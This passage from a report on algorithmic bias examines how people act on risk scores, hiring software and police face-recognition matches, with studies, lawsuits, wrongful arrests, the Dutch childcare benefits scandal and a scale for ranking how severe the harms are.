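| Total cost | 14.1% | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable cost (emergencies and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 26.7% | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness instead of cost nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those the model flagged. The model became worse at finding expensive patients but better at finding sick ones, and it predicted the emergencies and hospital stays that the programme was meant to prevent almost as well as before.

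Obermeyer and colleagues then contacted the manufacturer, which repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found the same problem. At equal scores, Black patients in its data had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than white patients. A trial version that used the same inputs and training process but predicted a combination of health and cost reduced the excess by 84%, to 7,758.

Doctors who saw the original scores did much less to correct them. Black patients made up 19.2% of those who enrolled. If doctors had chosen at random among patients with similar scores, the expected share would have been 18.3%, a difference that chance could explain. Choosing the patients with the most predicted illness at each score would have raised the share to 26.9%.

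## What people do with biased recommendations

The doctors in the hospital study could see both the score and the patient's file, but they enrolled only slightly more Black patients than random selection among patients with similar scores would have. Vendors and police forces still commonly respond to findings of bias by saying that a human makes the final decision.

To test that claim, researchers need to measure what people decide alone, what the system would decide alone, and what people decide after seeing its output. Suppose a recruiter working alone would interview half of the qualified men and half of the qualified women, while the software alone would pick 60% of those men and 40% of those women. After seeing the software's picks, she interviews 56% of the men and 44% of the women. Her employer can truthfully say that human review cut the gap from 20 percentage points to 12, even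 though there would have been no gap without the software.

### Choosing applicants with a biased assistant

*No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment run at the University of Washington. In it, 528 people recruited online screened résumés for 16 high- and low-status occupations, across 1,526 hiring scenarios. In each scenario, the participant chose three of five candidates to interview. Two candidates were white men, and two were equally qualified men who were both Black, both Hispanic or both Asian. The fifth was less qualified and was included to disguise the purpose of the study. The résumés indicated race through names and membership of groups such as an Asian student union.

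The researchers wrote the "AI" recommendations themselves, so they knew exactly how biased the advice was. Participants made some choices without advice and others with advice that showed no racial preference. In the remaining scenarios, the advice was either moderately biased, at a level based on tests of real models, or severely biased, with every recommended candidate from one race.

Participants chose the racial groups at equal rates when they received no advice or neutral advice, but when the advice was biased they chose the favoured candidates up to 90% of the time, whichever race it favoured. Even people who thought the recommendations were poor or unimportant were sometimes influenced by them. Participants who first took an implicit association test, which measures how quickly a person links a race with high or low status, were 13% more likely to choose candidates who did not fit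 the usual stereotypes. This effect was small compared with that of the advice.

Advice probably had close to its strongest influence in this experiment. The candidates were equally qualified, so participants had no better reason for choosing between them and lost nothing by following the recommendation. The participants weren't professional recruiters and had no stake in who got the job. Without advice, they chose equally between the groups, perhaps because they knew that researchers were watching, whereas audits of real employers have found gaps in callbacks. But a busy recruiter may never open the files that the software rejected, and so has less chance to correct it than these participants had. *BiasLab* (2026), which measures the leanings of language models on workplace questions, treats findings like these as a reason to test a model before anyone uses it for advice.

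### Judges who see a risk score

Judges have more training than online participants, and they often know things about a defendant that a score leaves out. In 2011 Kentucky began requiring judges to consider a risk score when setting bail. The law also made release without money bail the default for low- and moderate-risk defendants, though judges could override it. In *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score* (2019), Alex Albright compared decisions before and after the change and found that it widened the gap between Black and white defendants.

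Albright traced the increase to two causes. Judges in counties with larger white populations followed the new default more often, and individual judges were more likely to override it for moderate-risk Black defendants than for similar white ones. The first cause can widen a statewide gap even if every judge treats the races alike. In this invented example, both counties release half of all defendants without money bail before the law:

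| | White defendants | Black defendants | Released after the law |
|---|---|---|---|
| First county | 80 | 20 | 70% |
| Second county | 40 | 60 | 55% |
| Share released, both counties | 65% | 59% | |

A six-point gap between Black and white defendants has appeared, although neither county treats the two groups differently. The gap would close if the second county followed the default as often as the first, but retraining individual judges would not close it.

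Albright's later paper, *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (2023), separated the effect of the recommendation from that of the score behind it. A recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions in borderline cases by about 40%. Albright explains that a judge who releases someone on the system's advice has some protection from blame if that person commits a violent crime. If so, judges respond to who will be blamed as well as to the risk the score indicates, and changing the wording of the advice could change decisions even if the model stayed the same.

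Virginia introduced a risk score for sentencing people convicted of nonviolent felonies, partly to keep the lowest-risk ones out of prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac, 2019) found that judges gave longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. It found no robust evidence that reoffending fell, and judges appeared to rely on the scores less over time. Racial disparity did not clearly change statewide, though there was some sign that it increased in the courts that used the score most.

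The results were disappointing partly because judges continued to treat young defendants leniently. Youth is one of the strongest predictors of reoffending and so raises the score, but courts have long regarded young people as less to blame. This leniency is better understood as a disagreement about the purpose of a sentence than as a mistake in prediction, which is how a researcher would record it if they assumed that judges cared only about risk. So a human override can't be counted as an error merely because it makes the outcome less predictable from the score.

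### A randomised trial in Wisconsin

Kentucky and Virginia changed their rules for everyone at once, so other changes in the courts at the time could have affected the results. A trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, avoided this problem by randomly choosing the cases in which the judge saw a score. The score, the Public Safety Assessment, uses nine facts about a person's age, charges and record, but not race or sex. In *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making*, Imai, Jiang and colleagues (2023) analysed 1,891 first arrests from the trial.

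Showing the judge the score had little overall effect on decisions or on racial differences in them, but it appeared to widen an existing gap between the sexes. There was some evidence that the judge became less strict with women, whatever their risk, and stricter with men whom the score rated as risky. These subgroup effects are suggestive at best, because the trial was fairly small for such comparisons. If they are real, a score that ignores sex can still lead a judge to treat men and women more differently.

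*Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner, Imai and colleagues, 2024) uses the same trial to make a rare comparison with the system alone. It counts a decision as wrong if it imposed cash bail on someone who would have stayed out of trouble without it, or released someone without cash bail who then got into trouble. Wrong decisions are hard to count because nobody can observe how a person given cash bail would have behaved without it.

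Randomisation solves part of this problem. Suppose that in each half of the trial, 30 of every 100 people would offend if released without cash bail. In the half without scores, 20 are released and offend, so the judge must have imposed cash bail on the other 10. In the half with scores, 18 are released and offend, so the judge must have imposed it on 12. The improvement is two people per 100, whatever the unknown total is, because it is the same in both halves. The calculation can give only a range for the system alone, because the judge did not release some of the people whom the score would have released.

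Ben-Michael and colleagues found that the score did not make the judge's decisions more accurate in this court. Following the score automatically would generally have been worse than leaving the decision to the judge, with or without the score. It would also have imposed unnecessary cash bail more often on non-white people than on white people.

### A bail algorithm that might do better than judges

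A more accurate algorithm could reverse that ranking. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Jon Kleinberg, Himabindu Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained one on several hundred thousand New York City cases to predict which defendants would fail to appear in court. Judges had released nearly half of the 1% of defendants whom the algorithm rated riskiest, and more than half of those released failed to appear. In simulations, using the algorithm's predictions to decide whom to release could have cut failures to appear by up to 24.7% without changing the number of people jailed, or cut the number jailed by up to 41.9% without changing the rate of failures to appear.

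When the algorithm ranked defendants by risk alone and jailed as many as the judges had, about 90% of the people it jailed were Black or Hispanic, compared with 89% under the judges. When it also had to release defendants of every race at the same rate, the figure fell to 82%, which was these groups' share of all defendants, and failures to appear were still about 23% lower than under the judges. New York could therefore have had most of the benefit with a smaller racial disparity, but a court would have had to use race explicitly to enforce equal release rates, which raises the problem of disparate treatment.

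The simulation behind these results assumes that jailed defendants, if released, would have behaved like released defendants with the same recorded characteristics. If the judges had also relied on something that the records omit, such as a relative's promise in court to help, the algorithm would look better than it is.

The researchers could partly check this because some judges were more lenient than others and the court assigned cases to them more or less at random. Suppose a lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants and a strict one releases 80. The researchers take the lenient judge's 90, whose behaviour they can observe, and have the algorithm pick the riskiest 10 to jail. They then compare the remaining 80 with the 80 the strict judge released. This comparison doesn't require guessing how jailed defendants would have behaved, and the algorithm still did better than the strict judges.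 The check works only if the judges saw similar defendants, and it can't test an algorithm that would release people even the most lenient judges jail.

The simulation is based on two further assumptions that are harder to defend outside New York. The first is that judges consider only whether a defendant would return to court, as New York law required, but judges elsewhere also weigh danger to others. The second is that the algorithm replaces the judge. Judges in Kentucky and Virginia often overrode the scores they were given, so a court that gave its judges this algorithm as advice could not expect the simulated gains.

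### Officers who review face matches

When British police run a face search, a specially trained operator looks at the possible matches and an investigating officer then reviews any that the operator confirms, according to the government's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet*. In November 2026 HMICFRS, the inspectorate of constabulary, reported on how police carry out these searches on recorded images. According to Bot Mutiny's *UK Facial Recognition Wrongful Arrest Risk, HMICFRS* (2026), some investigators did not know that a result was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further enquiries before acting on it. Others knew but did not always make enough enquiries. In a small number of cases, officers relied so heavily on a result that they took inappropriate action.

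The inspectorate also found that officers had submitted blurred photographs and images with several faces, which makes the software's suggestions less reliable. CaraComp's *Facial recognition technology* (2026), citing the inspection, reports that British police made 291,341 searches in the year to March 2026 and that 74% returned at least one possible match. That left about 216,000 sets of faces for people to check. The figures do not show how many of these sets included the right person.

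Even a good check by officers may leave the relative disparity unchanged. If officers rejected nine in ten false matches whatever the person's race or sex, the laboratory's 99 false results per 1,000 searches for Black women would fall to about 10, and the 4 for Black men to 0.4. Far fewer innocent people would come under suspicion, but the rate for Black women would still be about 25 times the rate for Black men. To bring it down to the men's rate of 0.4, officers would have to reject 99.6% of the false matches of Black women. That seems unlikely, since psychologists have long found that people are worse at telling apart faces of races other than their own.

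Even rejecting nine in ten may be optimistic. In *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, White, Dunn and colleagues (2015) showed people a photograph with eight similar faces that software had picked, and asked whether any was the same person. The participants were wrong about half the time. Passport staff who did this work every day were no better than students, but specially trained examiners were about 20 percentage points more accurate. The software's mistakes are hard for a person to spot because it selects the most similar faces it can find.

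People and software can also do better together than either does alone. In *Face Recognition Accuracy of Forensic Examiners, Superrecognizers, and Face Recognition Algorithms* (2018), Phillips, Yates and colleagues found that averaging one examiner's rating with the best algorithm's was more accurate than averaging two examiners' ratings. But those examiners rated the photographs without seeing the algorithm's answer. A police operator starts from the faces the software suggests, so the operator's judgment is not independent of the software's.

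In December 2025 the Association of Police and Crime Commissioners (APCC) said there was no evidence that the bias in the British software had harmed anyone in an individual case, but attributed this to luck more than design. Such evidence would be hard to find because police do not always record their searches, as a campaigner from Big Brother Watch pointed out after the inspection. In audits summarised in Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight*, the data protection regulator also called for better training and clearer records.

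### Unchecked searches in New York

New York police policy requires a colleague to review a face match and a supervisor to approve it before it goes to detectives. The city's Department of Investigation reported on 17 November 2026 that the police did not always follow this policy. It found that they largely complied with the city's surveillance law but had gaps in training, oversight and record keeping, according to The Chief's *NYPD facial recognition practices face new scrutiny in watchdog report*.

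CaraComp's *Biometrics* (2026) reports that about 8,700 facial recognition searches by the department's Intelligence Division in 2025, roughly a third, had no supervisor's review. It attributes the roughly 26,000 searches reported for that year to the Facial Identification Section, while CaraComp's *Facial Recognition Systems* (2026) attributes them to the Intelligence Division. Someone may still have compared the faces in the searches that no supervisor reviewed, and the number of false matches among these searches is unknown.

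Investigators also reportedly searched with photographs of well-known people in place of the suspect's own, against department policy. Any match would then be a person who resembles the suspect's lookalike, and laboratory error rates don't apply to such searches. A reviewer's finding of no match also offers little protection if detectives can get a match from another unit. In an August 2025 letter, the Legal Aid Society (2025), which represents defendants who cannot afford a lawyer, described a case in which the Facial Identification Section reported no match for an image, and hours later a detective uploaded a possible match from a different police unit.

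### Which comparison each study supports

| Study | What it compares | Result for disparity |
|---|---|---|
| Wilson, Sim and colleagues | People alone, people with the system, and simulated advice | None alone; large with biased advice |
| Albright (2019) | Judges before and after a score and a default | Wider by race |
| Stevenson and Doleac | Judges before and after a score | No clear statewide change by race |
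| Imai and colleagues | A judge with and without a score, at random | Little change by race; perhaps wider by sex |
| Ben-Michael and colleagues | All three | Score alone harsher on non-white people |
| Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues | Judges alone and a simulated system alone | Narrower by race if release rates are equal |
| UK and New York police reviews | None of the three | Not measured |

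The police reviews examined whether officers followed procedure, so they cannot show whether face searches lead to more or fewer mistaken suspicions than detective work without them. Witnesses and officers who recognise someone from a photograph also make mistakes, and those mistakes may also affect some racial groups more than others. A force could begin to measure the difference by recording each face its operators accept or reject and what the investigation later found about that person. It could also mix in searches for volunteers known not to be in the database, without telling operators which searches these are. The share of false matches that operators accept in each group would show how much of the software's disparity the human check removes.

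## Reported cases: rejected applicants, wrongful arrests and withdrawn benefits

When people act on a system's biased or mistaken output, someone may miss out on a job, spend a night in a cell or lose a year's benefits. Court papers, regulators' reports and news stories sometimes record how this happened to a particular person.

These records vary in reliability. A judge deciding whether to dismiss a lawsuit assumes that the plaintiff's account is true and considers whether the law would then offer a remedy, so a refusal to dismiss doesn't confirm the account. A company that settles usually denies the allegations. A finding by a court or regulator that has weighed the evidence is much more reliable, but none of the three hiring cases below has produced one.

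### Amazon's recruiting tool

The best-known case of gender bias in hiring software rests on one Reuters story, which cited five people familiar with the project. Dastin (2018), in *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women*, reported that a team at Amazon had been building programs since 2014 to rate applicants from one to five stars. The team trained its models on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. By 2015 it had realised that its ratings of applicants for software developer and other technical jobs were not gender-neutral. The program marked down graduates of two women's colleges and résumés that contained the word "women's", as in the name of a women's chess club.

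Amazon's engineers edited the program to treat such terms as neutral. According to Privacy International's *After three years, Amazon stopped using an AI-based hiring tool*, the company gave up by early 2017 because it could not be sure that the program wouldn't find other ways to discriminate. That worry was reasonable, since a model can infer sex from many weak clues after its developers remove the obvious ones. Arab News' *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a version of the same Reuters story, adds that the program returned results almost at random, so it would have been useless even if it had treated men and women alike.

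Nobody has identified an applicant who lost a job because of the tool. Privacy International writes that Amazon abandoned the tool's "use", but Reuters reported only that recruiters looked at its recommendations and never relied on them alone. Amazon said its recruiters never used the tool to evaluate candidates. The case is fairly good evidence of how a model picked up a bias, but it doesn't show how much harm the tool did.

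Writing for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), Goodman argues in *Why Amazon’s Automated Hiring Tool Discriminated Against Women* that a tool looking for résumés like those in its training data is virtually certain to reproduce the existing workforce. The warning is fair for such tools, but it doesn't hold for every model trained on past hiring. The ordinary model that Li and colleagues tested chose a larger share of women than the recruiters had.

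### The iTutorGroup settlement

iTutorGroup hired people in the United States to tutor students in China online. The EEOC sued it in 2022, alleging that the company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. HR Dive reports that, according to the agency, the software rejected more than 200 applicants this way. One woman applied with her real birth date and received an immediate rejection. About a day later she sent the same information with a more recent birth date, and the company offered her an interview.

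Her second application was a correspondence audit with a sample of one. A single test is informative about a fixed age limit because the limit produces the same result every time. It would prove little about a human recruiter, who might have been inconsistent.

According to Norton Rose Fulbright, iTutorGroup agreed in 2023 to pay $365,000 while denying all the allegations. Split equally among 200 people, that would be about $1,800 each. The EEOC said the money would go to applicants whom the software had rejected because of age, and that the company had stopped hiring tutors in the United States.

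A programmer could write the alleged rule in one line without machine learning, although lawyers and journalists often describe the case as the first US settlement over discrimination by AI in hiring. The rule was also disparate treatment by both age and sex, because it would have rejected a 57-year-old woman but not a man of the same age.

### Mobley v. Workday

Bias in a trained model is much harder to prove than a written age limit. *Mobley v. Workday* is the first US lawsuit to broadly challenge AI screening software, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026).

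Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in February 2023. He alleges that he applied for more than 100 jobs through its platform and that every employer rejected him. BIN 1230's *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action* (2026) reports that some rejections allegedly came within hours, and that his résumé lists Morehouse, a historically Black college, which could have indicated his race.

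The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) describes one of Workday's tools, Candidate Skills Match, which extracts skills from the job posting and the application, compares them, and reports the match to the employer as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Employers can turn it off. The plaintiffs also allege that Workday's platform brought in pymetrics models trained only on a company's current employees. Workday told the court, without offering evidence, that this part of its product only connects employers to other companies' software.

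Judge Rita Lin rejected the claim that Workday meant to discriminate but allowed disparate-impact claims to proceed. She reasoned that, if the allegations are true, employers have delegated part of their hiring to software that recommends some applicants and rejects others. In May 2025 she also let people aged 40 or over join a collective action over age discrimination, a group lawsuit that includes only those who opt in. At that stage the claims had to be little more than plausible, and the ruling's only immediate effect was that other applicants would be notified of the case.

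On 22 June 2026 Lin ruled that the plaintiffs could also sue under California law, wherever they lived, because Workday allegedly designs and runs the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood explain in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday's Motion* that the company would be liable for its own conduct, not only for its customers' conduct. Lin also allowed a claim that the software screens people out through proxies for illness, such as medical leave, but dismissed a claim of bias against Asian Americans because the plaintiff had added it without permission. Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* reports that in July she refused to let Workday immediately appeal her ruling that applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the federal age-discrimination law.

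None of these rulings established that the software disadvantaged anyone. Workday says that its technology assesses only job qualifications and that it tests its products for harm to protected groups. The plaintiffs asked for the test data, but a magistrate judge denied the request in May 2026. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, report that attorney-client privilege covered the data because Workday's lawyers had selected it and used the results to give legal advice. A company can therefore say publicly that it tests for bias without giving the results to the people who allege bias. The judge also refused to make Workday produce its customers' applicant records, because it had no right to demand them from the customers, but ordered it to produce demographic documents about its own workforce, since it uses the same tools to hire.

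Without such data, the plaintiffs' long runs of rejections are weak evidence. By their own figures, employers received more than 356 million applications through Workday in 2024 and made more than 27 million offers, or about 7.6 offers per 100 applications. If every application had that chance, independently of the others, the probability of 100 rejections in a row would be

(1 − 0.076)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.0004

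or about one in 2,700. But popular jobs attract far more applicants per offer. At two offers per 100 applications, the probability is 13%. Among millions of applicants, many would have a record like Mobley's without any bias, and they are the people most likely to sue.

Sellers (2026), in *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice*, cites a larger figure from court filings, about 1.1 billion applications rejected using Workday's software in the period at issue. This figure is a rough guide to how many people the case could involve, but it doesn't measure how many applications an AI feature had scored.

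On 10 November 2026 Workday asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people had joined, and to refuse class actions over race, sex, age and disability. In the two filings, summarised in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also says that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data contained no ages, and declined to give an opinion on what caused the rejections. Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027.

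People joined the case because employers had rejected them, so their statements would describe rejections by employers with and without the disputed Workday features, whether or not those features were biased. This weakens Workday's argument that the plaintiffs describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, from 112 employers that had turned on a disputed feature and from nearly 500 that had not. A useful comparison would need the rejection rates of older and younger applicants at each employer, which nobody has produced so far.

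### Arrests after a face match

In October 2018 a thief took watches worth about $3,800 from a shop in Detroit. Police ran a face-recognition search on a poor still from the shop's camera, and it returned an old driving-licence photograph of Robert Williams, a Black man who lived in a suburb. A security contractor who had watched the video but had not witnessed the theft picked Williams from a set of photographs. In January 2020 officers arrested him in front of his wife and young daughters and held him for about 30 hours.

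The wrong match and Williams's arrest are not in dispute. Prosecutors dropped the case, and Detroit's police chief blamed sloppy investigative work. Williams sued with the ACLU's help, and in June 2024 the city agreed to pay him $300,000. It also agreed not to arrest anyone based on a face search alone, or on a photo line-up that directly follows one. The settlement also requires the city to review earlier cases in which a face search had led to an arrest warrant.

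Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who is also Black, for a carjacking in February 2023. She was eight months pregnant, and nobody had described the robber as pregnant. A facial recognition search had returned her 2015 mugshot, although police had access to a more recent licence photograph, and the victim picked her from a line-up. Police held her for about 11 hours, and prosecutors dropped the charges within weeks. She sued, but in 2025 a federal judge ruled for the detective because Woodruff had not shown that police lacked probable cause, the level of evidence US police need for an arrest.

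Christopher Gatlin, a Black man in Missouri, spent 17 months in jail after he was accused of assaulting a security guard at a train station and could not afford bail. The Washington Post reported in January 2025 that police had run a blurred image through facial recognition software. The guard had a brain injury and remembered little, and a body camera recorded a detective steering him toward Gatlin's photograph. It took Gatlin more than two years to clear his name.

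In August 2024, officers arrested Robert Dillon, a white man from Fort Myers, Florida. Police were looking for someone who had tried to lure a child at a restaurant in Jacksonville Beach, about 300 miles away. The software had reported a 93 percent match, and witnesses had picked Dillon from a line-up. Prosecutors later dropped the charge. ABC News' *Man sues law enforcement* (2026) reports that he is suing several agencies, though his claims about their conduct remain allegations.

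The "93 percent" was a similarity score, not a 93% chance that Dillon was the man. In *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition*, McConvey (2026) faults the city's police for treating search results as probable cause when they were only leads to investigate.

In all four cases a witness or contractor also picked out the photograph. Such an identification is weaker evidence than it appears, because the software has already chosen a face that resembles the culprit's. Suppose the evidence so far makes guilt and innocence equally likely, and a witness picks a guilty suspect from a line-up 70% of the time. If the witness would pick an innocent suspect found by ordinary detective work 10% of the time, being picked raises the probability of guilt to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.10), or about 88%. If the innocent suspect is a lookalike whom the witness would pick 60%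 of the time, the probability rises only to 0.70 / (0.70 + 0.60), or about 54%. These percentages are invented to illustrate why the Detroit settlement restricts line-ups as well as searches.

A wrongful arrest can do more harm when it happens far from the crime. McConvey (2026) reports in *False FRT match prompts lawsuit from Tennessee woman* that a Tennessee woman spent six months in jail after a facial recognition match by police in North Dakota. She alleges in her complaint that the police had no other evidence against her.

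In January 2026 police in England arrested Alvi Choudhury, a software engineer of South Asian heritage, at his home in Southampton after software matched him to footage of a suspect in a Milton Keynes burglary. Choudhury said he had never visited Milton Keynes and that the suspect looked about ten years younger. The Guardian reported that police held him for nearly ten hours. Thames Valley Police defended the arrest, saying that officers had made their own visual comparison after the software's match.

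### Counting the arrests

CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*, published in June 2026, reports more than a dozen US wrongful arrests linked to face recognition in recent years. In early 2024, the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people, knew of seven people whom police had wrongly accused after a face match, six of them Black. That count predates Dillon's case, so six in seven is no longer the current share.

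Black people make up about 27% of those arrested by US police. If they made up the same share of people wrongfully arrested after face matches, the chance that at least six out of seven would be Black is about 1 in 500. Their high share fits the higher false match rates that laboratories have measured for Black faces, but there are other explanations. Three of the six arrests of Black people were in Detroit, where most residents are Black and police reports from 2020 show that nearly all face searches were for Black suspects. Even if the software had equal error rates for all races, most people wrongfully arrested there would have been Black.

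Campaigners disagree about how to respond to the arrests. Better software and stricter rules might have prevented most of them, but *Police Use of Face Recognition Continues to Wrack Up Real-World Harms* (Guariglia, 2025) restates the view of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, that the technology is too dangerous for police even if it is fully accurate. That argument is more about surveillance than bias, so breaking down errors by race would not settle it.

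### Rite Aid's shoplifting alerts

Private companies can act on false matches too. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) alleged in December 2023 that the pharmacy chain Rite Aid had used face recognition in hundreds of stores between 2012 and 2020 to spot people it suspected of earlier shoplifting. When the software reported a match, employees followed customers, searched them, told them to leave or called the police. In one case they stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl.

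Rite Aid did not measure how often the alerts were wrong, but some errors were obvious. According to the FTC, a single stored image produced more than 900 alerts in over 130 stores within five days, which is more stores than anyone could have visited in that time.

The commission also alleged that false matches were more likely in stores in mainly Black and Asian areas, and that Rite Aid had placed the system unevenly. White people were the largest group in the area for about 80% of all its stores, but for about 40% of the stores with face recognition. Better software would reduce the disparity in false matches but would not change which stores used the system.

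Rite Aid disputed the allegations but accepted an order that banned it for five years from using face recognition for security. It also had to delete the images and any models built from them. The order included no fine and no compensation for customers.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

The Dutch tax authority pays working parents part of the cost of childcare. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for the risk of error or fraud, and officials checked the highest scorers by hand. One of the inputs was whether the applicant had Dutch nationality. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that officials had to look for problems in these applications without being told why they had scored high.

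A separate rule made the consequences severe. If parents couldn't document their full contribution to the cost, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. For example, a family that received €12,000 toward a €14,000 bill, but could prove it had paid only €1,500 of the remaining €2,000, might have to repay the full €12,000 because of the missing €500. Officials also refused payment plans to parents they accused of intent or gross negligence, and families lost savings, jobs and homes.

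Under such a rule, if officials check one group more often, more of its families lose their benefit, even if both groups make mistakes equally often. If 10% of families in each group have a gap in their paperwork, and officials check 15% of foreign applicants and 5% of Dutch ones, then 15 of every thousand foreign families lose their benefit, compared with 5 of every thousand Dutch families. An auditor who looked only at the families with gaps would conclude that each demand had a basis in the rules.

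The evidence that the Dutch tax authority used nationality is stronger than the evidence for any claim in the hiring cases. The Dutch data protection authority found in 2020 that this use was unlawful and discriminatory. A parliamentary committee described the treatment of parents as an "unprecedented injustice", and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. Later that year, the data protection authority fined the tax authority €2.75 million for this and related violations. In 2022 ministers acknowledged institutional racism in parts of the tax authority.

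How much of the harm the model caused is much less certain. Fraud teams also investigated all the clients of particular childcare agencies, and some families lost their benefits that way without any decision by the model. The number of victims therefore can't be used as a count of people whom an algorithm wrongly flagged.

Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected. Nearly 70,000 people later applied for redress, and by 2025 the government had recognised more than 40,000 of them as victims. Each is entitled to at least €30,000, so the basic payments alone come to more than €1.2 billion. Many have claimed more for their actual losses, and some waited years for a decision.

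Child protection services also took more than 2,000 children of affected parents into care. Statistics Netherlands compared affected families with similar ones and found no sign that the scandal had made such measures more likely. The total therefore does not measure the scandal's effect, although many reports present the removals as a result of it. The comparison can't rule out that debt broke up particular families.

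### From a case to a rate

Cases can reveal a chain of events that statistics leave out. A false match rate does not show that a detective had steered an injured witness, and a model's list of inputs does not show that a missing €500 could cost a family €12,000.

Even a well-documented error may not be an error caused by bias. Suppose the software falsely matches one group R times as often as another. The share of false matches in the first group that would not have happened at the second group's rate is

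(R − 1) / R

If the group's false match rate is four times the comparison group's (R = 4), three-quarters of the group's false matches are due to the disparity. The other quarter would have happened anyway, so no one can tell from one man's arrest whether the disparity caused the false match that led to it.

Some cases are also more likely than others to become public. A false arrest is counted only if the defendant learns that police used face recognition, and The Washington Post found in 2024 that police often did not disclose it. Someone who pleads guilty to get out of jail may never find out. Journalists and civil-rights lawyers have looked especially for racial bias, which makes a Black victim's case more likely to be published, while poverty and lack of legal help may keep other cases hidden. If two groups each suffered 100 wrongful arrests, and the public learned of 8 in one group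 and 4 in the other, the first group would have twice as many published cases despite having the same number of wrongful arrests.

Which hiring cases get reported depends partly on what applicants can detect. Reuters reports that experts attribute the small number of lawsuits partly to applicants not knowing when employers use AI. The iTutorGroup applicant could expose an age limit by changing the birth date on her application, but someone rejected because of a proxy for a protected trait has no single answer to change. Successful cases will therefore tend to involve crude, explicit rules, even if subtler bias in trained models is more common.

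Dividing the known cases by the number of searches does not give the true rate either, because nobody has counted the wrongful arrests that went unreported. One reported case among the hundreds of thousands of searches that British police make each year therefore does not show how rare such arrests are. Detroit's review of its earlier warrants starts from police files instead of publicized cases, so it could find mistakes that no journalist or lawyer had heard about.

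## How serious the harm is

Christopher Gatlin spent 17 months in jail after police ran a blurred image through face recognition software. A job applicant may lose one interview because hiring software scored them slightly too low. Both outcomes can result from bias, but hardly anyone would call them equally serious. A regulator that can't pursue every disparity needs some way to rank them by seriousness.

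### Tests of severity

The United Nations' *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* (2011) describe what companies owe to people whose rights their business affects. According to the commentary, reprinted in Shift's *Pillar 2*, the severity of an effect depends on its "scale, scope and irremediable character". Scale means how grave the harm is, and scope means how many people it reaches. A harm is irremediable if nothing can put the victims back where they were. A month in jail is irremediable in this sense, whereas an agency can repay a withheld benefit with interest. The commentary adds that small companies can also have severe effects and must then take measures that match their severity. For example, a vendor with twenty employees may screen applicants for a hundred large firms.

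The seriousness of the harm also depends on whether people can learn of an automated decision and contest it. Suppose two welfare offices each wrongly stop the benefits of 1,000 people. One office explains its reason, and 600 people appeal and get their money back. The other gives no reason, and only 50 do. Both offices made the same number of mistakes, but the first leaves 400 people without their benefits and the second leaves 950.

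The other test is whether the operator knew about the harm. Knowledge matters for blame and for predicting whether the harm will continue, though it doesn't change what the victim loses. British police chiefs returned to a lower face-matching threshold knowing that it increased bias. According to the Federal Trade Commission, Rite Aid never measured how often its shoplifting alerts were wrong. The test has to include what an operator could easily have found out, because otherwise companies would be better off not checking.

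### From questionable to egregious

A biased outcome is questionable if somebody ought to justify or correct it but each person loses little and can recover. It is egregious if the loss is grave and hard to reverse, especially if the operator carried on after it knew or should have known. Here is how the five tests apply to some of the outcomes in earlier sections:

| Outcome | Loss to one person | People affected | Can anyone undo it? | Can the person find out and contest it? | Did the operator know? |
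|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skewed job advertisement | One vacancy never seen | Perhaps most women in the intended audience | Mostly, by advertising again | Hardly ever | The platform did, once researchers published their tests |
| Small scoring gap | A slightly lower chance of an interview | Thousands, for a large vendor | Partly, by applying elsewhere | Rarely, since rejections seldom give a reason | Only if someone compared the groups |
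| Rejection by many employers | No chance at any of the jobs | About 3,600 of the people with four applications in the pymetrics records | With difficulty, after lost earnings | The person sees the rejections but not what links them | The vendor could; each employer sees only its own decisions |
| Discriminatory fraud investigation | A home search, sometimes debt | Up to about 1,000 a year in Rotterdam | Money, yes; privacy, no | The person knows of the investigation but not why | Rotterdam changed the model's inputs four times before suspending it |
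| Wrongful jailing | Hours to months in a cell | More than a dozen known US arrests | No, only compensate for it | The person can fight the charge but may never hear of the face search | Police could have checked more before the arrest |

The ranking of harms depends mostly on the size of the loss and whether anyone can undo it, and a particular case can rank higher or lower. Rejection by many employers is not biased if the applicant is unsuited to every job. A fraud investigation that ends after officials check some bank statements does less harm than a year without work. The Dutch childcare benefits scandal ranks with the jailings among the most egregious cases, because families lost their homes, the government has recognised more than 40,000 victims, and the tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful.

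### When the tests disagree

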